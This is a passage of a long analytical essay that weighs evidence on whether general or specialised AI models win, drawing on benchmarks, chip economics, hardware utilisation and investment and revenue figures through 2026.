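General models also replaced specialised systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the evidence here is weaker. In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems. People translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaProof then wrote proofs in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a learned model with a program that deduces geometric facts by fixed rules. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, which argues for specialised models, cites both generations of AlphaGeometry as evidence that a formal language for one subject makes reasoning easier to check.

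Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. They took two to three days, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), whereas contestants get nine hours.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with general language models, enough for gold (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In July 2026, language models from RedNote and Huawei each scored 42, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants.

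Reports of other perfect scores need some care because the olympiad's organisers graded only the RedNote and Huawei entries, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). An investor ran four more models on the problems himself and had AI agents grade the answers. All four received full marks, including one from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. When general and specialised systems both score 100%, their olympiad results don't show which is better.

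The sequence meets almost none of the conditions for a fair comparison between specialised and general systems. The problems changed each year, the later models were newer, and the scores don't show how much computation any system used or how much olympiad mathematics was in its training. The sequence does show that exact, machine-checked feedback during the contest, which looked like a decisive advantage for the specialised systems of 2024, wasn't necessary for a perfect score two years later.

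### Finance, medicine and science

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a financial language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 569 billion tokens. The model beat general models such as GPT-NeoX on financial tasks, but GPT-NeoX had used only about a third as much training computation, so the extra computation may explain part of the lead. Bloomberg's researchers didn't test the model against GPT-3 on these tasks because they had no access to GPT-3.

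GPT-4 then outperformed BloombergGPT. Within two months of GPT-4's release, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) cited studies in which the new general models did better than fine-tuned ones on some language tasks.

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine. They combined several ways of prompting GPT-4, such as showing it worked examples similar to the question, without giving it extra medical training. GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and needed about a tenth as many calls to the model.

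GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 were built on different base models, however, so GPT-4 may have won because its base model was stronger. Microsoft also sells access to GPT-4, which gives it a commercial interest in the result. The study shows that a hospital in late 2023 didn't need a specialised model to answer exam-style questions, but it can't show whether medical training would have improved GPT-4.

Recent tests are better designed for that question because they compare specialists with closely matched general models. *Medmarks* (2026), a large suite of medical benchmarks, compares several medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The medical models did better on most datasets. Each is the same size as its general counterpart and costs the same per answer, so this is fairly strong evidence that medical fine-tuning can help.

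*Medmarks* also shows that the gain can disappear quickly. On one part of the suite, a newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored slightly higher than one of the medical models (0.559 to 0.552), but the medical model kept a clear lead on another part (0.476 to 0.413).

Some of the specialised models' advantage comes from remembered facts, which a general model can look up. *MedMeta* (2026) tests whether models can write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It compares Google's general model Gemma with MedGemma, the medical version. When the models had to rely on their training alone, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When both received relevant source material, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference. The researchers suggest that a good search system may be a better investment than fine-tuning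 for this kind of work.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at the subject it was tuned for. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the general and medical versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two tests of medical jargon, which should favour the specialist. The medical version did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms. The researchers examined the models' internal components and found that fine-tuning had made the model rely too heavily on those that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge. The study covered only one family of small models, so the result is more a warning about careless fine-tuning than a reason to avoid it.

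In science more broadly, *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports an average score of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four science-specialised ones. The questions require models to interpret images of experimental evidence in context, so knowing scientific terms isn't enough. The two averages are hard to compare, though, because the 24 general models vary in size and date and there are only four specialised ones. The newest specialised model the researchers discuss, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0% and beat several middling general models.

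In October 2026, *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* compared Jev, a specialised decision model, with six frontier models on 13 benchmarks. Jev scored above the frontier models' median on three benchmarks and below it on ten. It came first on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 97.6% against a median of 95.5%. It came last on MathQA, a set of maths word problems, with 75.0% against a median of 92.7%.

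Jev led mostly on tests where nearly every model scores above 90%, and did worst on tests that require calculation or several steps of reasoning. A buyer who needs quick answers to fairly simple questions might still prefer it if it costs much less to run. But the tests cover broad knowledge and reasoning, so a specialist probably wouldn't have its biggest advantage on them.

### Chess, proteins and the weather

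Separately trained specialists have their most secure advantage on problems that aren't mainly about language. In chess, Goldfeder and colleagues point out that writing a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen isn't particularly difficult. The rules are exact, so a program can work out the consequences of each move, and a modern engine examines millions of positions per second. Every game also ends in a clear result that the engine can learn from. A language model that reasons in words examines far fewer positions and uses much more computation on each.

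A general model that can run other software could start a chess engine and copy its moves. It would then play as well as the engine, but the specialised system would be choosing the moves. So a fair test also needs rules about which tools each system may use.

In protein structure, the specialist's advantage comes from its data. AlphaFold learned to predict the position of every atom in a protein from laboratory measurements of real proteins and comparisons between related protein sequences. Books and websites contain a lot about proteins, but very little that would teach a model where to put each atom.

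Specialised neural networks for weather forecasting learn from decades of measurements on a global grid, and their forecasts can be compared with what happened a few days later. Once trained, such a network can produce a ten-day forecast in minutes, while a conventional simulation of the atmosphere needs a supercomputer.

Specialised weather models compete mainly with conventional simulation, not with chat models. The case for specialists here is therefore a little different from the case in medicine or programming. Frontier models mostly haven't competed with them, because learning to predict text is poor preparation for producing a grid of temperatures or a set of atomic positions. General models could compete in future if their developers trained them on such data, but progress in language may not carry over.

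### When the simplest specialist wins

Many scientific fields now have their own foundation models. Developers pre-train these on large amounts of data from one field, such as DNA sequences, and then fine-tune them for particular tasks. They are much narrower than a chat model but broader than a system built for one task. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether this middle level of breadth is worth the resources it requires.

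Researchers compared foundation models with small models trained from scratch on data from a single task, across more than 50 tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting. To build the small models for genomics and satellite imaging, they started with standard image-recognition networks. An automatic search then adjusted how many neighbouring inputs each layer combines and how far apart those inputs are. They then tuned the training settings and trained the network on the task.

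For forecasting they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old. It predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of earlier values:

prediction = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

Here x₁ is the most recent value, x₂ is the one before it, and so on. The largest version has 513 parameters: 512 weights and one constant. If the data are hourly, it uses about the last three weeks of values.

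| Field | Best foundation model | Single-task model |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics (average score) | 0.725, with 1.9 million parameters | 0.761, with up to 10.5 million |
| Satellite images (average score) | 78.80, with 337 million parameters | 77.85, with up to 32.4 million |
| Forecasting (average error, lower is better) | 0.538, with 5 million parameters | 0.551, with up to 513 |

The single-task models won in genomics and came close in the other two fields. In genomics they also beat a 2.5-billion-parameter foundation model, which scored 0.697. The whole procedure for fitting the forecasting model was more than 30 times faster than a single fine-tuning run of one of the large foundation models.

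Earlier researchers had missed how close simple forecasting methods come to foundation models, mostly because they hadn't tuned the simple methods properly. A popular automatic forecasting tool, which usually looks back only about five values, had an average error of 0.896. The best foundation model cuts that error by 40%, but its error is about 2% lower than that of the well-tuned version. Xu and colleagues found that many developers had compared their foundation models only with other foundation models.

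This is one of the fairer tests, since the single-task models used no outside data and never needed much more computation than fine-tuning a foundation model. But it is from 2024, and newer foundation models may do better. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that biologists use genomics models for exploration, which the benchmarks don't measure.

The result complicates the case for both sides of the argument about specialisation, because it suggests that a very narrow model can still be the best value. Pre-training on a whole field should have helped through transfer. Yet even when Xu and colleagues cut the task data to a fifth, which should make transfer matter most, no more than two foundation models in any field beat the single-task models.

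But it also counts against the expectation that every profession or science will get its own large model. In language processing, researchers largely switched to fine-tuning pre-trained models after BERT, a broadly pre-trained model from 2018, beat models built for single tasks by a wide margin. Nothing similar had happened in these three fields by 2024. Making a model broad within one field may add a lot of cost without giving it the advantages of a truly general model.

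### A generalist in an auction

*Economy of Minds*, the simulated market in which an agent with all four tools failed to take over, looks at first like direct evidence for specialisation. It is unusually well controlled in one respect, because all the agents use the same language model with fixed parameters and so have identical training data, training computation and dates. They differ only in their written instructions, tools, bids and wealth.

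At each step of a task, the agents whose instructions apply can bid to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the final agent receives a reward if the task succeeds. Agents also pay rent, and the experimenters replace those that run out of money with agents whose instructions a language model has revised. A new agent automatically bids slightly more than its current rivals, and that bid never changes.

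The number of generalist agents rose briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks, then fell back to one. By late in training, there were five to eight copies each of the agent that searched company filings and the agent that searched the web. Under its revised instructions, the generalist had to break up questions, cover every year, prefer company-wide totals, use consistent accounting definitions and check every number against its source. The filings specialist's instructions became more exact about filings.

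The experimenters measured how many copies of each agent survived, not how well each one answered questions. In a more direct comparison on the financial questions, the market of specialists averaged 52.5%, while a single agent with the same underlying model and all the tools scored 45.0%. But the specialists, unlike the single agent, had adapted over 30 training tasks. Another system, whose agents had every tool and could improve with experience, scored 50.0%.

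On mathematics problems, the specialists averaged 43.9%, compared with a published score of 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent. The specialists' headline result of 57.0% was their best run.

Dividing instructions may therefore help with some tasks and hurt with others. If anything, the experiment shows that one general model can fill all the specialised roles.

### The results side by side

The table leaves out chess, protein structure and weather, where frontier models have hardly competed.

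| Task | Winner | Margin | Cost ratio | Fairness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: o1-ioi against o1 | Derived specialist | 541 rating points | Specialist used far more computation per problem | Same parent, unequal attempts |
| Programming: o3 against o1-ioi | General | 510 rating points | Unknown | Winner was newer and had more training |
| Programming: small specialist against Qwen3.6 | Derived specialist | 48.5% to 40.8% | Similar per token | Good |
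| Programming: GLM-5.2 against large specialist | General | 66.0% to 59.4% | Similar answer length, prices unknown | Same test, but the winner taught the loser |
| Olympiad mathematics, 2025 against 2024 | General | 35 points to 28 | Unknown | Poor: different years and problems |
| Medical exam: GPT-4 against Med-PaLM 2 | General | 27% fewer errors | General needed about a tenth as many calls | Different parents |
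| *Medmarks*: medical models against their parents | Derived specialist | Ahead on most datasets | Equal | Good |
| *MedMeta*: conclusions with sources supplied | Neither | Not significant | Equal | Good |
| Medical jargon | General | Ahead on both tests | Equal | Good, but one model family |
| Jev against frontier models | General | Ahead on 10 of 13 benchmarks | Unknown | Broad tests, not a specialist's home ground |
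| Genomics | Single-task model, over foundation models | 0.761 to 0.725 | Similar to fine-tune | Good |
| Forecasting | Foundation model, over single-task models | About 2% less error | About 10,000 times as many parameters | Good |

In the fairer tests of language models, specialists win somewhat more often than they lose. General models' largest wins come mostly from comparisons in which they were newer, had more training or started from a stronger parent model. In programming, specialising seems to have improved performance about half as much as moving to the next generation of general model. It raised o1's rating by 541 points, while o3, the next general model, was rated 1,051 points above o1.

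A specialist's lead is likely to be temporary if its task depends on language and reasoning, because the next general model will probably be better at both. The specialist's developers can respond by specialising the new model, as Nvidia's team did, but then they depend on general models continuing to improve. Leads last longer where the data aren't text and a small model can already do the job, as with the 513-parameter forecaster. In those fields a better chat model doesn't make the specialist obsolete, and replacing it would save little.

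## Do chips favour specialised systems?

The 513-parameter forecaster needs hardly any hardware, but most AI work needs a great deal. There is good evidence that specialised chips beat general-purpose ones, and chips designed for AI now far outperform ordinary processors. But it doesn't follow that chips favour specialised AI.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, must handle almost any sequence of instructions, so its designers compromise between many kinds of work. A graphics processor, or GPU, uses most of its space for simple units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying lists of numbers by grids of parameters. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares two efforts to train a network that could recognise cats. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, another team did the same job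 with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

But nearly all neural networks rely on this operation, including chat models and models that only read X-rays. GPUs and newer AI chips are specialised for a type of calculation, regardless of how many subjects a model covers.

### When a specialised chip pays for itself

Specialised chips took a long time to catch on because general-purpose ones were improving so quickly. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares computers with electric motors. In 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. For $11.50, a family could buy a universal motor and attach it to different appliances. Universal motors died out because powerful motors stayed expensive and cheap ones stayed weak, so no single design could suit both a fan and a blender. General-purpose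 chips avoided this problem for decades because new ones soon outperformed any specialised chip a buyer had paid for.

That changed when progress slowed. The performance that a dollar could buy in general-purpose chips rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that a specialised chip is worth buying when

S ≥ ((1 + g)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + g))

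where S is how many times faster it is than today's general-purpose chip, and g is the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips. T is the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would keep a buyer supplied with general-purpose chips, each replacing the last. The right-hand side is the average speed of those chips over the T years, compared with the first of them.

How much faster a specialised chip must be to break even depends on sales, because its buyers have to cover its design cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume a fixed cost of $30 million, plus $50 to make each chip. A general-purpose chip costs $100 in total and lasts four years. If a company sells 167,000 specialised chips, the price of each has to include about $180 of the fixed cost, which brings it to $230. The same money would buy 2.3 general-purpose chips, enough for 9.2 years. If general-purpose chips improve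 by 48% a year, those chips would be about 10 times as fast on average as the first one, so the specialised chip has to be about 10 times as fast as that first chip to break even.

At 8% improvement a year, the same tenfold speed-up pays off with sales of only 27,000 chips. This number shouldn't be taken literally, because each specialised chip costs about $1,160 at that volume and the formula assumes that its owner uses it for 46 years.

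A data centre is a more realistic example and gives a similar answer. Its owner can buy ten general-purpose chips at once for $1,000, so a specialised chip that replaces all ten is worth up to $1,000, even if it lasts only four years. The specialised chip's designers can charge that little if they sell at least 31,600. If the design costs $80 million, the top of Hooker's range for a new chip, they would have to sell about 84,000.

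These thresholds favour calculations that many people need, and a general model is a good way to pool demand from many tasks. If 1,000 tasks share one general model, each needs to supply enough work for only about 32 of the 31,600 chips. A specialist that needed its own chip design would have to supply enough work for all 31,600 from a single task. Specialists can avoid this problem by running on ordinary GPUs, but then they use the same hardware as their general competitors.

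### The hardware lottery

Chips may have more influence on which methods succeed than on how broad the resulting systems are. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

A lack of suitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to it because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Several projects built special machines for AI in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mostly for programs that applied explicit logical rules. Neural networks succeeded after researchers found in the 2000s that they could train them on GPUs, whose development the video game industry had paid for.

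Chips also favour some neural networks over others. Capsule networks, which are meant to recognise rotated objects more reliably, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about transformers, the type of network behind most chat models. If chip designers optimise for transformers, alternatives such as text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps, may never get hardware that suits them. Switching is even harder because code has to be rewritten for a different chip. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost at $11 a line, or about $1.1 million for a program of 100,000 lines.

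None of this favours narrow networks over broad ones, as a transformer trained only on protein sequences runs on the same chips as a chat model. Specialised systems that follow long chains of hand-written rules are at the greatest disadvantage, because they can't make much use of thousands of identical units. Just before GPUs made large neural networks practical, Szabo predicted that software full of specialised methods would take over intellectual work. The hardware lottery may partly explain why his forecast has aged badly, though it's hard to know how hand-written software would have done with equally suitable chips.

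### Why most AI chips wait for memory

To produce one token, a chip normally has to read all of a model's active parameters from memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, can read about 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, or the whole model about 300 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most about 300 tokens a second, while most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle.

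Batching lets the chip use those units. The server collects requests from, say, 50 users, reads each parameter once and applies it to all 50 requests. In principle, the chip then produces up to 15,000 tokens a second in total, although no single user gets an answer any faster. The gain is limited because the chip also has to read a record of each conversation, and its arithmetic units eventually all become busy.

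The alternative is to reduce the need to fetch parameters. Cerebras, another chip company, does this with a chip that is 57 times the size of Nvidia's H100 and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The company claimed 1,800 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B. In one informal test, Simon Willison, a software developer outside the company, got 1,833 from its public demo (Willison, 2024, *28th August 2024*).

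### Chips built for one model

Some newer chips are much more specialised. Etched (2026) announced a working chip in June and said it had more than $1 billion in signed contracts. According to Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*, the chip has a transformer's main calculations fixed in its circuits. But Etched says its systems also run Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so the chip may be more flexible than that description suggests. The company also calls its throughput (total output per second) and latency (the delay in answering) best in class, but this is a sales claim rather than a measurement.

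Etched's list of models also includes DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, which are all families of general models. Hardwareluxx adds that the hardware is meant to run mixture-of-experts models with trillions of parameters at close to the chip's top speed. Etched is therefore aiming a very specialised chip at some of the largest general models.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has gone furthest. Its HC1 chip has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B built into its transistors, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, its chief executive, Bajic, claims 17,000 tokens a second for each user. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the company said in February 2026 that this was 73 times as fast as an H200, at a tenth of the power.

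Taalas tested its own chip and Nvidia's newer B200, but took its figures for Cerebras and Groq from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The kaitchup blog post *Taalas HC1* confirms that the public demo is extremely fast, but the blogger has worked for Taalas as a contractor.

| Chip running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second for one user | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas's own test |
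| Cerebras | about 2,000 | publicly reported, cited by kaitchup |
| Cerebras, August 2024 | 1,833 | one reading by Willison |
| Groq | about 600 | publicly reported, cited by kaitchup |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | implied by Taalas's 73-fold claim |

The 73-fold lead isn't quite like for like, because Taalas stored most of the parameters in 3 bits and the rest in 6, instead of the usual 16. Bajic admits this makes the answers somewhat worse, and kaitchup says the effect on quality is clear. Compression would also speed up an H200. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 4 gigabytes, and the H200 could in principle read it 1,200 times a second. Taalas's lead would then be about 14-fold.

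The energy saving depends on how many users each chip serves at once. Running at 73 times the speed on a tenth of the power would mean using 730 times less energy per token, but that figure assumes a GPU serving one user, which is close to the least efficient way to run it. If the H200 served 50 users at nearly the same speed each, the difference would shrink to about 15-fold, unless the Taalas chip can also serve many users at once. A commenter in *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)*, a forum discussion of Bajic's essay, cited an Nvidia figure of 12,000 tokens a second in total for an H200 on a slightly larger model. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the number is close to what the memory calculation predicts.

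The main drawback of building a model into a chip is that the chip's owner can't update the model. Hooker reports a rule of thumb that new hardware makes economic sense only if it will be used for more than three years, and few language models stay competitive for that long. Llama 3.1 8B was already at least 18 months old when Taalas announced the chip.

Taalas tries to solve this problem by making replacement cheap. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and the company says it needs about two months to turn a new model into hardware. If this cut the fixed cost per model from $30 million to $1 million (an invented figure), the required sales in the data-centre calculation above would fall from 31,600 chips to about 1,050, which some popular specialised models could reach.

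Large models would be harder to put on chips. The second Taalas chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips. Each chip would hold different parameters, so each would presumably need its own version of the two layers.

The big chip companies seem to regard specialised chips as additions to their general-purpose hardware. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, and wants Taalas's chips to work alongside its own GPUs. A Russian-language report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), says AMD completed the purchase in November for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and now sells a system based on it for very fast responses. Nvidia still calls its GPUs the "general-purpose workhorse" for training and inference.

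### What an idle chip costs

A chip costs its owner nearly as much when idle as when busy. Utilisation, the share of time a chip spends doing useful work, can therefore affect cost more than model size does.

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to rent. When fully busy, it can answer 3,000 calls an hour with a general model or 30,000 with a small specialist, so at full use the specialist costs a tenth as much per call. But the general model serves many kinds of customer and keeps its chip busy 60% of the time, while the specialist has only one task and is busy 3% of the time. The general model therefore answers an average of 1,800 calls an hour and the specialist 900, which makes the specialist twice as expensive per call.

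| | General model | One specialist | 20 specialists on a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour at full capacity | 3,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Utilisation | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| Calls answered per hour | 1,800 | 900 | 18,000 |
| Cost per call | 0.17 cents | 0.33 cents | 0.017 cents |

The specialist ends up twice as expensive as the general model. It would break even at 6% utilisation, which is the general model's 60% divided by the tenfold saving.

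Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia claimed that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than large ones, but this assumes the hardware is fully used. At the utilisation rates in the example, a small model that would be 10 times cheaper on fully used hardware costs twice as much as the large one, and one that would be 30 times cheaper is only a third cheaper.

Even with good planning, utilisation can be low because a firm needs enough capacity for busy periods. Demand for a single task tends to fluctuate more, relative to its average, than combined demand for many tasks. Suppose each of 100 tasks averages 100 calls an hour with a standard deviation of 50, and a firm wants capacity for three standard deviations above the average. Serving the tasks separately requires capacity for 250 calls an hour per task, or 25,000 in total, and utilisation is 40%. If the tasks fluctuate independently,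 their combined standard deviation is 500, so one shared system needs capacity for 11,500 calls an hour, and utilisation rises to 87%.

Demand for real tasks doesn't fluctuate independently, because most offices are busy at the same times of day. The benefit of sharing would therefore be smaller. The owner of a specialised system can also save up work that isn't urgent and rent a chip for one hour a day. This would suit a hospital that summarises letters overnight, but not a bank that has to check card payments as they happen.

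Several specialised models can also share a chip. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, enough for eight separately trained models the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Sharing reduces idle time, but requests for different models can't share a batch because the chip has to read each model's parameters separately.

Adapters solve much of this problem by letting requests for many different specialists share a batch. In the last column of the table, 20 specialists with 900 calls an hour each raise the chip's utilisation to 60%, which restores the full tenfold saving. Running the adapters takes some extra time, so a real server would have a bit less spare capacity than the table implies.

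This gives derived specialists a hardware advantage over separately trained ones, because only specialists that share a parent can share its parameters in a batch. Chips with a model built in also favour derived specialists. Bajic says the HC1 supports adapters, so one hard-wired general model could be the base for many specialists.

### Phones and other local devices

Idle time matters less on a phone because the owner has already paid for the hardware, so a model that runs for only two minutes a day adds nothing to its price. The model also works without an internet connection, and private data can stay on the device.

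Phone chips are already highly specialised. Thompson and Spanuth found that general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip. The rest went to circuits for particular jobs, such as graphics and neural networks. Memory is a tighter limit on which models a phone can run. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which a modern phone can hold, but one with a trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes. If the phone's memory delivers 60 gigabytes a second, the small model can produce at most 40 tokens a second, and batching can't raise the total because there is only one user.

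*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* argues that specialised models should benefit from these limits, and that small expert models could move AI out of data centres and onto phones. This is plausible for narrow tasks, since a small model has less room for unrelated skills, but the paper doesn't test the idea. Siraj and Barbati's energy measurements suggest that small models save energy on short jobs but can waste it on long ones, where they fail and have to start again.

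Small models don't have to be specialised, either. In November 2026, Willison was running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. In the home-automation test described earlier, small general models handled most kinds of call without fine-tuning for the job.

Where a phone does need specialised models, deriving them from one general model also saves storage. Twenty separate models of 1.5 gigabytes each would take up 30 gigabytes, while one such model with 20 adapters of 60 megabytes each would take up 2.7 gigabytes.

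## Which kind of AI is getting the money, the engineers and the computing power?

Szabo predicted that specialised machines would win in the marketplace, so the most direct check is where money, engineers and computing power have gone. By late 2026, a few companies that develop general models had far more money and computing power than the specialised firms they are usually compared with. Engineers are harder to count, and all the totals depend on which firms are classed as specialised.

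### Capital

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. The category covering infrastructure, models, research and governance, which includes the developers of general models, received $143.2 billion, or 42%. Eighteen categories devoted to particular industries or uses together received about $94 billion, or 27%. The largest of these were healthcare ($11.8 billion), pharmaceuticals ($10.6 billion), cybersecurity ($8.4 billion), autonomous vehicles ($7.9 billion) and robotics ($7.8 billion). Most of the rest went to categories like data management and cloud computing, which serve both general and specialised AI.

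Only 311 of the 3,499 AI companies newly funded in 2025 made generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. But generative AI companies, old and new, received about half of the money.

Investment became more concentrated in 2026. From January to September, investors put $495.5 billion into AI companies, and 46% of it went to OpenAI ($132 billion) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models ($95 billion) (data from CB Insights, reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026)). In November, Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale on record (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). That was nearly as much as the 18 specialised areas attracted in the whole of 2025.

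The share of AI venture funding that goes to general developers varies a lot from quarter to quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI raised $172 billion, roughly three-quarters of the total, according to Crunchbase figures reposted by CryptoRank (2026). In the third quarter, the biggest rounds for general developers made up only about a fifth of the total. OpenAI raised $10 billion, Safe Superintelligence $5 billion, and Mistral and Moonshot $3.5 billion each. UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026) cites a report by the accounting firm KPMG that investors were moving beyond models into data centres, chips and energy.

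Some specialised firms have also raised very large sums. The self-driving company Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026, more than Anthropic raised in its September 2025 funding round. Helsing, a European defence company, raised $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Physical Intelligence, which makes models for controlling robots, raised $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion.

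In cybersecurity, start-ups are building their own foundation models to run companies' defences automatically. These start-ups helped automated security operations tie for second most popular category of first-round ("seed") deals in the third quarter of 2026 (Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026)). The most popular category was securing AI itself, and most of the companies in it protect AI agents. Most agents run on general models, so some of the money for specialised firms is a by-product of spending on general ones.

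Smaller firms also need more revenue to attract investors than they did a few years ago. DataTribe, an investment firm that specialises in cybersecurity, says a start-up now needs about $3 million in annual revenue for a strong second funding round, up from the earlier rule of thumb of $1 million.

### How the definition changes the totals

None of these figures measures exactly what the argument over specialisation is about. Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, reported that investors had put $73.6 billion into "GenAI application startups" in the first three quarters of 2025. That category included OpenAI and Anthropic, which make general-purpose models, so the figure doesn't show how much went to specialised products. Without one OpenAI round of $40 billion and one Anthropic round of $13 billion, the total is $20.6 billion.

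Small models are also hard to classify, because the companies best known for large models make them too. Fortune (2025) lists Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among the developers of small models. A hospital that switches from OpenAI's largest model to its smallest will spend less, but it is still buying a general model from the same company.

Robotics companies are hard to classify for the opposite reason. Stanford HAI counts robotics as a separate area, so it looks specialised, yet Physical Intelligence is trying to build a general-purpose "brain" for many kinds of robot. AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is a similar case. It works on world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, and a good one could be useful for many tasks.

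The biggest difficulty is that many specialised products run on rented general models. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million a year to a legal AI company, which pays Anthropic $400,000 of that for calls to Claude. Someone classifying by product would count the whole million as specialised, while someone classifying by model would count $400,000 as general. Adding up the two companies' revenues would count the $400,000 twice and give a total of $1.4 million.

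Here is how much the general side's share of AI investment changes with the definition:

| What counts as general | Period | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, models, research and governance | 2025 | 42% |
| All generative AI companies | 2025 | 50% |
| Everything outside the 18 specialised areas | 2025 | 73% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | January to September 2026 | 46% |
| The same, plus xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and Moonshot | January to September 2026 | 52% |

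The last row is approximate because it combines figures from CB Insights, Crunchbase and KPMG. It also leaves out every smaller general developer. Specialised firms would have a majority under some of these definitions, but only if the money for data management, cloud computing and data centres were also counted as theirs.

The databases also use different definitions of an AI company. For the third quarter of 2026, CB Insights' figures imply that AI took 55% of global venture funding, while Crunchbase put the share at almost two-thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). This gap of about ten percentage points between two reputable databases is a good reason not to read much into small changes in AI's share.

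### Revenue

Revenue is better evidence than investment of what customers want. Companies often quote it as a run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Run rates are unaudited and based on the assumption that sales will continue at the recent pace.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 to $81 billion a month later (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*). The only recent figures for OpenAI come from an anonymous source, who told Reuters in October that the company had given investors a figure of $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)). At the start of 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated about $19 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI.

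Prices could be misleading if investors were paying a large part of each customer's bill. The accounts that Anthropic filed before its share sale suggest that this was no longer true of Anthropic in 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. In the second quarter, the company had made an operating profit of $974 million. (Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but most of that came from changes in the accounting value of notes and other financial contracts.)

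Anthropic's revenue from customers covered nearly all its operating costs. That doesn't prove each call to its models was profitable, and the company has since committed to far higher spending. Few specialised firms publish similar accounts, so their revenue is hard to compare.

### Engineers

Specialised and application firms may well employ more engineers than the general developers do. The 3,499 AI companies newly funded in 2025 would employ about 35,000 engineers if they had just ten each. Anthropic, a general developer, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, after growing by about 170% in a year. That is a small workforce for its revenue, which was more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months.

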